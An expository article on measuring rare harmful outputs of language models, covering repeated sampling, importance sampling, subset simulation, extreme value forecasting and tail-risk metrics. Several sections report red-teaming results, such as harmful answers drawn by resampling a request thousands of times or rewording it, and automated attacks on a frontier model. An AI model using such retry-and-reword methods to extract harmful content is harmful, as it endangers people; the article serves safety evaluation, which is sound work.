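Two more imaginary models, D and E, answer the same 1,000 prompts. Model D has a 1 in 1,000 chance of responding harmfully to each prompt. Model E always responds harmfully to one prompt and never to the other 999. Both have an average harm rate of 0.1%, so if an evaluator draws 1,000 responses to every prompt, each model will produce about 1,000 harmful responses in a million. The models differ in their at-least-one-failure rate, the share of prompts with one or more harmful responses.

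| Responses per prompt | Model D: prompts with a failure | Model E: prompts with a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.1% |

The calculation is the one behind pass@k, with failures in place of successes.

A developer can study E's single fault and perhaps repair it, while D's failures could follow any prompt. A malicious user who can retry a prompt a few thousand times will probably get a harmful answer from D to any prompt, but from E to only one.

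D can have a high at-least-one-failure rate without being more harmful on average, because for a given average harm rate, the at-least-one-failure rate is highest when the risk is spread evenly across prompts. Interpreting the rate also requires knowing the number of tries. A language model that samples without truncation gives every possible response a nonzero probability, so the rate approaches 100% for any such model with enough tries.

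*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) argues that safety evaluators should ask whether harmful content can appear at all. It nearly always can, so it is more useful to ask how often it does. The paper also concludes that testing a single output systematically underestimates a model's vulnerability. This is true if vulnerability means the number of prompts that can produce harmful content, but a single random response to each prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average harm rate.

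Suppose that the 1,000 prompts come from a much larger population with the same mix, and the evaluator can collect a million responses. Collecting one response to each of a million prompts gives a standard error of about 0.003 percentage points for either model. But the evaluator can't distinguish D from E this way, because with a new prompt each time, every response from either model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. With 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the evaluator can distinguish them if the sample includes at least one of E's bad prompts. There is a 37% chance that it doesn't, and E's standard error rises to 0.1 percentage points, as large as the failure rate itself.

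Evaluators can sample one response to each of many prompts to estimate the average, then check whether the failures are concentrated by sampling another 100 responses to each prompt that failed. E's bad prompts will fail all 100 retries, while any given prompt under D has about a 90% chance of passing them all. Evaluators should leave the original failure out of the retry count, because prompts picked for failing regress to the mean. They should also retry a random sample of the prompts that passed, because most prompts with a low but nonzero failure rate will have passed the first time.

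### Counting tries until the first failure

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) measures how many responses it takes to get the first unsafe one. If responses are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, the average count is 1/p, so it contains the same information as p. The count is still meaningful when attempts affect one another, as when an attacker rewords a request after each refusal.

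Some prompts won't produce a harmful output within the allotted number of samples. The evaluator then knows only that the first failure would take more samples than that, just as a medical researcher knows only that a patient was still alive when a trial ended. Statisticians call such observations censored. Treating these prompts as permanently safe would understate the risk.

Davidov and colleagues train a model to predict from a prompt how many tries it will take to get a harmful output, then adjust the predictions to give a lower limit that should hold for 90% of new prompts. To make good use of a limited total number of tries, they set each prompt's maximum according to its prediction. They skip some prompts at random, more often those that would need many tries, and give the remaining prompts more weight to compensate. They have to set the maximums before sampling, because adjusting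 them in response to the results would invalidate the guarantee.

The method was tested on 99,442 sentences. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, received the first half of each sentence and wrote the rest, and an automated classifier labelled the toxic completions. The limits held for close to 90% of prompts, but the experiment took about 30 million responses, which is why it used such a small model. The guarantee also applies only to the prompts as a whole. An evaluator can't pick out the prompts with the highest limits, which are the ones someone would most like to declare safe, and assume that 90% of those limits hold too.

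If sampling stops at the first failure and that failure comes on try n, estimating the failure rate as 1/n gives too high a value on average. When the true rate is 1 in 1,000, this estimate averages about 7 in 1,000.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

For each of 313 harmful requests, Angell and colleagues compared one answer from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, with 10,000 answers sampled randomly at temperature 1. The requests came from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, with no added tricks to get around the models' training. A small language model trained as a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

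| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With greedy decoding, Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to one request. The rise between the columns is not entirely due to the number of tries, because greedy decoding is also a different setting from random sampling. Still, the number of requests with a harmful answer kept growing with more random samples, so a handful of tries would miss most of these failures.

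The ranking of models also changed. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B at smaller sample counts, but more at 1,000 samples per request. This is probably because Qwen's risk is more concentrated, as in model E, and Llama's is more spread out, as in model D. Which model is safer therefore depends on whether users ask a few times or thousands of times.

The results put only very loose limits on the average harm rate. If 74.0% of requests drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, the average share of harmful answers could be as low as 0.0074%, if each of those requests drew only one, or in principle as high as 74%, if every answer to them was harmful.

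Grading errors are a more serious concern, because 10,000 tries give the judge 10,000 chances to make one. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never answers harmfully would still appear to fail about 63% of the requests. For Olmo, false alarms could have affected at most 17.9% of requests, even if every flagged answer was harmless. A judge that erred equally often on Llama-3.1-8B could therefore not account for most of its 74.0%. But a judge may well make more mistakes on a model that refuses less clearly.

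Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that the choice of grader can change the measured failure rate. They drew 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests from Llama 2-7B at a temperature of 0.8, without changing the wording. Llama failed on 100% of the requests under a crude test that counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure, but on 50% when a language model graded the answers by StrongREJECT's criteria. Some of the answers counted as failures were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

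When Nguyen and colleagues drew only one answer to each of the same requests, neither grader found any failures. This is consistent with half the requests failing at least once in 100 tries, which requires an average failure rate of only 0.5%. Zero failures in 50 answers rule out only average rates above about 6%.

The experiment by Angell and colleagues is also limited to small models that answer without reasoning first, in conversations of a single exchange. Even 10,000 tries miss many rare failures, since a request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer on each try has a 37% chance of producing none. Hardly any ordinary user would send these requests, so the results show what repeated attempts can get from a model rather than how often harm occurs in normal use.

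### Tests of current frontier models

Developers of the most capable models have mostly sampled many prompts, with few responses to each. Williams and colleagues, for example, graded one response per conversation. This works for estimating an average rate, but it can't show which prompts would fail on a second or a thousandth try.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) also reports averages. On harmful requests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, the model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% on Anthropic's consumer site. The grading was deliberately strict, and many flagged responses discouraged the user while giving some procedural detail.

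The consumer figure leaves 0.47% of responses flagged, but that average doesn't show how the risk is spread across requests. If every request carried the same risk, about 99% of requests would produce at least one flagged response within 1,000 tries. If 0.47% of requests always failed and the rest never did, the share would still be 0.47% after 1,000 tries.

The card gives some results as 100% with no margin of error, such as an earlier model's responses to harmful requests about child safety. Even a perfect score should come with an upper limit on the failure rate. Anthropic's new test of influence operations, for example, generates ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. No failures in all 160 conversations would rule out failure rates above 1.9% if the conversations were independent, but only rates above 17% if conversations from the same scenario always turned out alike.

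Attack tests come closer to repeated sampling, because an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic reports that an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan tried to get useful information about hacking from Fable 5.1 and failed on all 100 harmful queries. If those queries are a fair sample, the same attacker might still succeed on up to 3% of similar ones. Tests in which the attacker changes its wording also don't measure how often a user would succeed by repeating the same request.

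No one seems to have published an equivalent of the 10,000-answer test for a current frontier model. The full test takes 3.13 million responses per model, which would be affordable for short answers (about $31,000 at a cent each), but long tasks with tools would cost far more. Even this test would have only about a 10% chance of catching a harmful answer that a request produces 1 time in 100,000.

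## Estimating probabilities too small to count

Counting works badly for failures rarer than about 1 in 10,000, because evaluators need to observe around a hundred failures to get a reasonably precise estimate. They have three main alternatives. With importance sampling, they collect responses from a model that fails more often and correct for the difference. With subset simulation, they approach the rare event in stages, each common enough to count. With extreme value extrapolation, they measure the riskiest prompts in a small test and project how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. All three can require far fewer samples than counting, but they rest on assumptions that evaluators often can't check from those samples.

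### Importance sampling

Suppose a model, the target, responds harmfully to a certain prompt once in 10,000 tries. The evaluator samples from a different model, the proposal, which responds harmfully more often:

1. Draw N responses from the proposal.
2. Have the grader pick out the harmful ones.
3. Give each harmful response y the weight p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the target's probability of writing exactly that response and q(y) is the proposal's.
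4. Add up the weights and divide by N.

estimate = (1/N) × sum of p(y)/q(y) over the harmful responses

The weights correct for the proposal producing harmful responses more often than the target does. If 1 in 10,000 of the target's responses is harmful and the proposal makes every harmful response exactly 1,000 times as likely, 10% of the proposal's responses are harmful, and each of those has a weight of 1/1,000. About 90 of 900 draws will be harmful, which gives an estimate of 90 × 0.001 ÷ 900, or 1 in 10,000. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful response that the target can.

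How precise it is depends on two things, which Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate in a formula for the variance. Divided by the square of the true rate, it becomes

relative variance = (1 − r + D)/(r × N)

Here r is the share of the proposal's responses that are harmful. D measures how unevenly the proposal boosts the different harmful responses, and it is zero if the proposal boosts them all by the same factor. A relative error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01. With r at 10% and D at zero, reaching that precision takes 900 draws. In direct sampling the proposal is the target, so r is 0.0001 and the same precision takes about a million draws.

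No real proposal has a D of zero, and D is hard to keep small for long responses. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a response as the product of its token probabilities, so the weight is also a product. If the target gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A few responses with weights that large can dominate the estimate.

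Grading errors also distort the estimate more than they do in direct sampling. In the 900-draw example, a harmful response has a weight of 0.001, but an ordinary refusal has a weight of about 1.1, because the target refuses slightly more often than the proposal. If the grader wrongly marks one refusal as harmful, the estimate rises by about 0.0012, which is twelve times the true rate.

### Harmful requests and harmless rewordings

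Angell and colleagues used a less safe variant of each target model as the proposal for importance sampling. They tested the method on the 313 harmful requests that they had also put to each model 10,000 times. It matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough for rates near 1 in 10,000. They also estimated how often two models made up facts or flattered the user in response to ordinary but leading questions. On these questions, importance sampling had a larger advantage over direct sampling for the rarer behaviour.

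A perfect proposal that was harmful 10% of the time would reduce the number of samples needed by far more, a factor of about 1,100 when the model's own rate of harmful outputs is 1 in 10,000. Part of the gap probably arises because many of the requests had higher rates, where there is less to save, and the rest comes from uneven weights.

Direct sampling is a weak check on the method at very low rates, where the method would be most useful. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a direct sample of 10,000 contains one harmful response on average, and the exact 95% confidence interval based on one such response runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left out the requests for which direct sampling found no harmful responses. Their results provide good evidence that the method works for rates around 1 in 1,000, but hardly any for rates near one in a million.

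Estimates that take less computation made it practical to test how much the wording of a request affects the probability of harm. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to get around the target models' safety training. Rewording often changed the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated harm probability was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording.

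Nobody has checked the figure of 1 in 8 million, but direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. The table shows how many requests in a subset of 100 produced at least one harmful answer in 100 tries.

| Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

This comparison shows that a precise harm probability for one wording is a poor guide to what happens when the next user asks for the same thing in different words. It doesn't show that rewording raises the risk on average, because it compares one wording with the worst of 25. An evaluator who has cut the samples for each request by 95% should probably use the freed samples to test more wordings.

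Importance sampling also requires the exact probability of every response under both models. A developer can calculate these, but an outsider who can only send prompts to a commercial model usually can't. For models that reason before answering, the calculation has to include the reasoning, which may run to thousands of tokens. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the method to such models and to longer conversations, but they didn't test either extension.

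### Subset simulation

Subset simulation needs only prompts and responses. In place of the models' probabilities, it needs a severity score that rises gradually on the way to the event. The evaluator chooses a series of increasing thresholds t₁, t₂, …, tₘ, the last of which defines the event, and uses the fact that a response can't reach a high threshold without also reaching the lower ones:

P(score ≥ tₘ) = P(score ≥ t₁) × P(score ≥ t₂, given ≥ t₁) × … × P(score ≥ tₘ, given ≥ tₘ₋₁)

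A probability of 1 in 10,000 can therefore be written as the product of four probabilities of 1 in 10, each of which can be estimated well from a sample of 1,000.

Eshra and colleagues published a version for language models, called RareTrap, in September 2026. They used it to estimate how often a response runs on to an extreme length, which wastes computing power and money. The severity score is simply the number of tokens. RareTrap works as follows:

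1. Generate 1,000 random prompts and measure the length of the response to each.
2. Set the next threshold at the length that the longest 10% of responses reach, and keep the 100 prompts behind them.
3. Make a chain of small random changes to each of these prompts. If the response to a changed prompt falls below the threshold, discard the change and count the previous prompt again. Nine steps from each of the 100 prompts complete a new set of 1,000.
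4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the current set reaches the target length.
5. Multiply together a factor of 0.1 for each completed stage and the share of the last set that reaches the target.

The table shows a run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, with a target of 20,000 tokens.

| Prompt set | New evaluations | Threshold in tokens | Share of the set reaching it | Running estimate |
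| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 878 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 900 | 1,719 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 900 | 8,118 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 4 | 900 | 20,000 | 33.5% | 0.000335 |

The estimate from 3,700 evaluations is 0.1³ × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000. With 3,700 direct samples instead, the evaluators could have expected about 1.2 responses that long, with a 29% chance of seeing none.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), which applies the same statistics to network failures, notes that the product is unbiased under ideal independent sampling from fixed levels. Its variance comes mainly from the conditional probabilities at each stage. With independent samples, the Sonnet estimate would have a relative standard error of about 17%, and direct sampling would need roughly 100,000 evaluations to match it. The real error is larger because each changed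 prompt resembles the one before it. For each further tenfold drop in probability, the staged method needs 900 more evaluations, while direct sampling needs ten times as many.

The figure of 1 in 3,000 applies to prompts that RareTrap built from random numbers and the vocabulary of a small language model. It does not estimate how often Sonnet's users see such responses. The prompts were strings of tokens, and a safety filter blocked 73% of them in the first set. When Eshra and colleagues changed the prompt distribution by taking the vocabulary from a different model, some estimates moved by nearly two orders of magnitude. For Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimated chance of a response over 20,000 tokens was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.93% with another. Giving every model the same prompts allows a fair comparison, but only on those prompts.

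To check RareTrap's accuracy, Eshra and colleagues ran it five times in each of four settings and compared the averages with direct sampling. All four averages fell within the 95% intervals. The researchers claim accuracy only for probabilities large enough to estimate by direct sampling, which excludes the much rarer events that would justify using the method.

Ties between scores can also make the estimate too low. If many responses have the same length, well over 10% of them may reach a threshold, but RareTrap still multiplies by 0.1. In one run on Qwen3-14B, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two consecutive stages. Every response in the set had already reached 275 tokens, so the correct factor for the second of these stages was 1, and multiplying by 0.1 would have made the estimate ten times too small. Eshra and colleagues give no estimate for that run.

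Length suits this method unusually well, because a response has to pass 8,000 tokens on its way to 20,000. Many serious harms have no such scale. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data. A grader can easily tell whether the data are gone, but no natural score measures how close the agent came to deleting them. A grader could rate near misses, but the stages only help if prompts that cause near misses are also more likely to cause the harm itself.

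### Tests against known probabilities

Checking an estimate of 1 in 100 million takes billions of samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, made this possible by using tiny language models with one to four layers. They estimated the probability that a model would choose one particular token next, given a random prompt from one of eight precisely defined distributions, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The models always chose the most likely token, so all the randomness came from the prompts.

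Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion prompts from each distribution through each model and selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method then had a budget of only 65,536 runs. (Even the reference figures are rough at the bottom of this range. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a standard error of nearly 50%.)

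They tested two approaches. The first, importance sampling over prompts instead of responses, samples more of the prompts that push the model towards the chosen token, then weights each prompt by how likely it was under the original distribution. The second uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally before choosing a token. It splits each prompt's activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, so 65,536 prompts yield about 4.3 billion artificial cases. Importance sampling gave the more accurate estimates, and both did better than direct sampling.

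This ranking depends on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which their error measure couldn't handle, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody estimating an unknown probability could make this adjustment. Using the same models and prompts, they show that the raw importance sampling estimates are often zero for the rarest events, because the search never finds a prompt that triggers them. Recombining activations avoids the zeros but overestimates the probabilities, especially for the rarest events.

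Parulekar and Liu also tried multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation, on the activations. Their severity score is the chosen token's lead over the highest-scoring other token, which is negative until the event occurs. Splitting's estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more scattered from one event to another. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination did best because it usually overestimated the probability. Someone deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept may reasonably prefer that bias.

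Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling over responses by comparing its estimates with reference probabilities for more than 300 harmless events, some as rare as one in a billion. Their models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, are larger than Wu and Hilton's but still very small by current standards. Their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion in the family that was easiest to verify, even when the work of preparing the proposal is included.

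The individual estimates were still rough. For GPT-2 events rarer than 1 in 10 million, Yang and colleagues drew 128 responses per estimate. On average across these events, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the reference value. Estimates this rough can distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but they can't show whether a new model is twice as safe as the old one.

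### Extreme value extrapolation

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst prompt will be among the millions that users send after release. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a harm probability of at most τ, then for n independent prompts

chance that at least one has a harm probability above τ = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their reworded requests and used it to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because the random split could put versions of the same request in both groups. This approach also can't predict harm probabilities above the highest in the evaluation set. If no prompt in the set has a harm probability above 5%, the estimated chance of seeing such a prompt later is zero, however many prompts users send.

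Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate beyond the largest observed value. Just as the average of many independent measurements tends to follow a bell curve, the largest of many independent values tends, under fairly general conditions, to follow one of three families of curves, whatever distribution the values came from. An evaluator who knows which family applies can fit its tail to the highest values in a small sample and extend the fitted curve to values the sample didn't reach.

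Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with harm probabilities. They convert each prompt's harm probability p into a score,

s = −log(−log p)

which increases with p. They then assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel family, for which the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above s is close to a straight line, a × s + b, with a negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. In n prompts, the riskiest should be roughly the one that a share 1/n of all prompts exceeds, so

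forecast score of the riskiest prompt = −(log n + b)/a

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the harm probability. Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have harm probabilities of at least 1 in a million and the top 0.1% of at least 1 in 10,000. In base 10, −log p falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds.

| Number of prompts | Harm probability of the riskiest prompt | Source |
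| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0001% | evaluation |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | evaluation |
| 10,000 | 0.22% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts at the top. If the figure for 1,000 prompts had been about three times lower, the forecast for 100,000 would have been nearly six times lower, at 0.29%.

In their main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries as the evaluation and forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

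However, the forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method's forecasts are therefore usually informative but occasionally useless, and they have no margin of error to show which are which.

The Gumbel method was much better than assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. A bell curve fitted to all the scores underestimated the riskiest query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. When Jones and colleagues forecast how often queries would exceed a given harm probability, the bell curve missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average and the Gumbel method by less than one. The bell curve's fit depends mostly on typical queries, which are a poor guide to extreme ones.

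Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous fact, because a developer can calculate it without sampling. A model could convey the same fact in many other sentences, so the probability of that one sentence understates the probability of harm. In a smaller and more realistic test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a key term. Their forecasts of the riskiest query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. But 100 answers are too few to measure harm probabilities much below 1%, and collecting that many for each of 1,000 queries takes 100,000 responses. Both Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues suggest that importance sampling could reduce the number of responses needed.

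Small risks add up over many prompts, so a release can be unsafe even if the forecast for its riskiest prompt is low. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 queries.

These results cover deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the evaluation. A service that answers a billion prompts a day handles a million times as many as an evaluation of 1,000, and no one has checked a forecast across so large a gap. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the evaluators did. Replaying recent traffic, as in deployment simulation, would help with ordinary users but not with attackers who change their approach in response to the model.

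### Failures that the samples never reach

All three methods can miss a whole region of failures without any sign of error. Importance sampling estimates may be exactly right on average even when nearly every one of them is too low.

Suppose a model responds harmfully once in 10,000 tries, and half of its harmful responses are in English and half in a rare dialect. The proposal responds harmfully 10% of the time, almost always in English, and produces a harmful response in the dialect only once in 100,000 tries. There is a 99% chance that 900 draws from the proposal include no harmful response in the dialect. The evaluator then sees about 90 harmful responses with nearly identical weights, so the estimate looks very precise, but it is about 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. In the other 1% of cases, a single harmful response in the dialect, with a weight of 5, raises the estimate to about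 56 times the true rate.

By the variance formula, this proposal would need about 2.5 million draws for a relative error of 10%. That is more than direct sampling would need, even though the proposal produces harmful responses 1,000 times as often as the target. The evaluator can't see this from the weights, because the sample lacks the response that would reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues warn that observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". In their simulated example, most batches of samples miss the neglected region and so severely underestimate how uneven the coverage is.

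Subset simulation has the same problem when a failure has no intermediate stages. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a phrase that takes a model straight from short answers to 20,000 tokens. There is a 90% chance that none of the first 1,000 prompts contains the phrase. The later sets are made by slightly changing prompts that already produced fairly long answers, so they may never come near it. The thresholds would still rise smoothly, but the final estimate would leave out the 1 in 10,000 prompts that contain the phrase. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues tested the method of Dorman and colleagues, which also moves through possible outputs by local changes, it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

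Extrapolation can miss harm caused by rare triggers. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 always causes harm because of an unusual trigger. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, and its ten riskiest prompts may still lie on a perfectly straight line. In the example above, the highest harm probability forecast among a million prompts was 6.5%, but about ten of those prompts would cause harm every time.

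Wu and Hilton studied activations partly because their method doesn't have to find an example of the failure. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a kind of scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but estimating the code's probability is easy because all codes are about equally likely. Real failures rarely have such a convenient structure. A method that never needs an example has to rely on assumptions about how the model works, such as that the two parts of its activations are independent, and these assumptions can also fail without any sign.

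Evaluators can check an estimate by repeating it with proposals or starting sets built in different ways. If the estimates disagree, at least one of them has probably missed some failures, but they may also agree because they all missed the same ones. Evaluators can also collect an ordinary direct sample, which gives an upper limit that doesn't depend on knowing where the failures are. If 10,000 direct responses are all harmless, the evaluator can rule out an overall rate of harm above about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, whatever language or dialect the failures are in. In the dialect example, that limit is six times the importance sampling estimate, and the true rate lies between them. The same calculation doesn't work for samples from a proposal, because if the proposal never produces the dialect, even 10,000 harmless responses give no information about harm in that dialect.

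## Metrics that show a narrowed range or a dangerous tail

Estimating a harm probability requires only a yes-or-no label for each response. When graders give scores instead, the evaluator has to choose which statistics to report, and that choice can change which model looks safer. Model C, which causes a disaster once in 1,000 responses, is safer than model A by most common measures and more dangerous by a few. Measures of lost coverage disagree in similar ways, and they also depend on what the evaluator compares the model with.

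### Exceedance curves and quantiles

An exceedance curve gives, for each severity threshold, the chance that a response is at least that severe. Lower scores are more severe on the scale used for A and C, so the exceedance probability at a score t is the share of responses that score t or less.

| Score at or below | Model A | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 25% | 2.4% |
| 40 | 2.3% | 0.10% |
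| 30 | 0.38% | 0.10% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 0.10% |

The two curves cross at a score of about 24. C is much safer if serious harm starts at 40, but A is safer if it starts at 20. No single number can show a crossing, so the whole curve is the most informative measure of harm when there are enough data to draw it.

The curve requires a severity score, which can be simple. For responses that fall into repetition, Eshra and colleagues use 1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄, where Dₙ is the share of the response's n-grams (sequences of n consecutive items) that are distinct. The score is 0 for a response that never repeats itself and approaches 1 for one stuck in a loop.

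To read a quantile from the curve, the evaluator fixes a share of responses and looks up the corresponding score. The 1% quantile, the score that the worst 1% of responses don't exceed, is about 35 for A and 57 for C. A quantile doesn't depend on how bad the responses below it are. If C's disasters scored −1,000 instead of 10, its 1% quantile would still be 57. A small change in the chosen share can also change the quantile abruptly. C's 0.1% quantile is 10, but its 0.2% quantile is 51.

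Averages are even less informative about severe outputs. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, give a short proof. Suppose harm is measured from 0 upwards and averages μ. If a share α of the outputs lies just above a severe threshold τ and all the others cause no harm, the average is only about α × τ. Any share below μ/τ is therefore compatible with the average. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average harm of 0.01 allows nearly 2% of outputs to be worse than 0.5. (It doesn't allow more than 2%, by a standard result called Markov's inequality, so a low average does limit severe harm, but loosely.)

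In one of Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments, the share of responses above a threshold and a high quantile moved in opposite directions. They gave models 700 harmful prompts, and an automated classifier estimated the probability that each response was harmful. Additional safety training of Qwen-3.5-4B reduced the share of responses with a probability above 0.4 from 43% to 35%, but the 90th percentile rose from 0.707 to 0.738. The rise is small, and a classifier's confidence is not the same as severity, but reporting only one of these figures would have hidden the difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, they report the median because the higher quantiles were close to 1 under every training method and couldn't distinguish between the methods.

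### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average score of the worst stated fraction of outputs. It is also known as conditional value at risk, or CVaR. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as an average of quantiles:

expected shortfall at level α = (1/α) × ∫₀^α q(u) du

where q(u) is the quantile for a share u. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, use an equivalent formula:

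expected shortfall at level α = q(α) − (average shortfall below q(α))/α

A response's shortfall is how far its score falls below q(α), or zero if it doesn't. In their example, 4% of runs score 0, 8% score 0.5 and 88% score 1. The worst 10% of runs are all those that scored 0 and three-quarters of those that scored 0.5, so they average 0.3. The formula also gives 0.5 − (0.04 × 0.5)/0.1 = 0.3.

Unlike a quantile, expected shortfall gets worse when the worst outputs get worse. It still doesn't settle the comparison between A and C.

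| Measure | Model A | Model C | Safer model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 70 | 75.9 | C |
| 1% quantile | 35 | 57 | C |
| Expected shortfall at 5% | 39 | 58 | C |
| Expected shortfall at 1% | 30 | 50 | C |
| Expected shortfall at 0.1% | 19.5 | 10 | A |
| Share below 20 | 0.04% | 0.10% | A |

At the 1% level, disasters make up only a tenth of C's worst responses. The other nine-tenths average about 54 and hide them. At the 0.1% level, C's worst responses are all disasters. The verdict switches at a level of about 0.14%. (It switches back below about 0.008%, because A's bell curve continues below 10, but nobody should trust a bell curve that far out.)

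An evaluator therefore has to choose the level to suit the rarity of the harm in question, ideally before seeing any results. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* derives a bound that shows why this matters most for rare harms. Changing the level from α to α′ can move expected shortfall by at most

(range of scores) × |α − α′| / (smaller of the two levels)

The metric can change by at most a fifth of the range when the percentage goes from 5% to 6%, but by the whole range when it goes from 0.1% to 0.2%. For C, that second change raises the metric from 10 to about 30.

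Expected shortfall adds nothing to the average when the grader only labels responses as harmful or harmless and the harm rate is below the chosen level. Bourigault and colleagues prove a general version of this. If fewer than a share α of runs miss the top score, then

expected shortfall at level α = (average − (1 − α) × top score)/α

Suppose harmless responses score 1 and harmful ones 0. Models with harm rates of 0.1% and 0.2% have averages of 0.999 and 0.998, and expected shortfalls at 1% of 0.9 and 0.8. The gap looks larger with expected shortfall, but both metrics rank any such models in the same order.

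### Expected shortfall in practice

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) calculates expected shortfall for 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models, two of them also among the 11 tested, graded each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. *SHARP* converts each of the four harm scores h to −log(1 − h), which spreads out the most severe scores, and adds the results. Its main measure is the average of this total over the worst 5% of prompts (about 45).

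They conclude that averages understate tail risk, but their results offer little support for this. The models rank in the same order by average and by expected shortfall, except that two neighbours, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, swap places. Their averages were 0.449 and 0.463, and their expected shortfalls were 3.78 and 3.50. Perhaps average and tail risk really are correlated across these models. But the comparison of A and C shows that a 5% level would probably miss a difference in much rarer failures, and 901 prompts are too few for a much stricter level.

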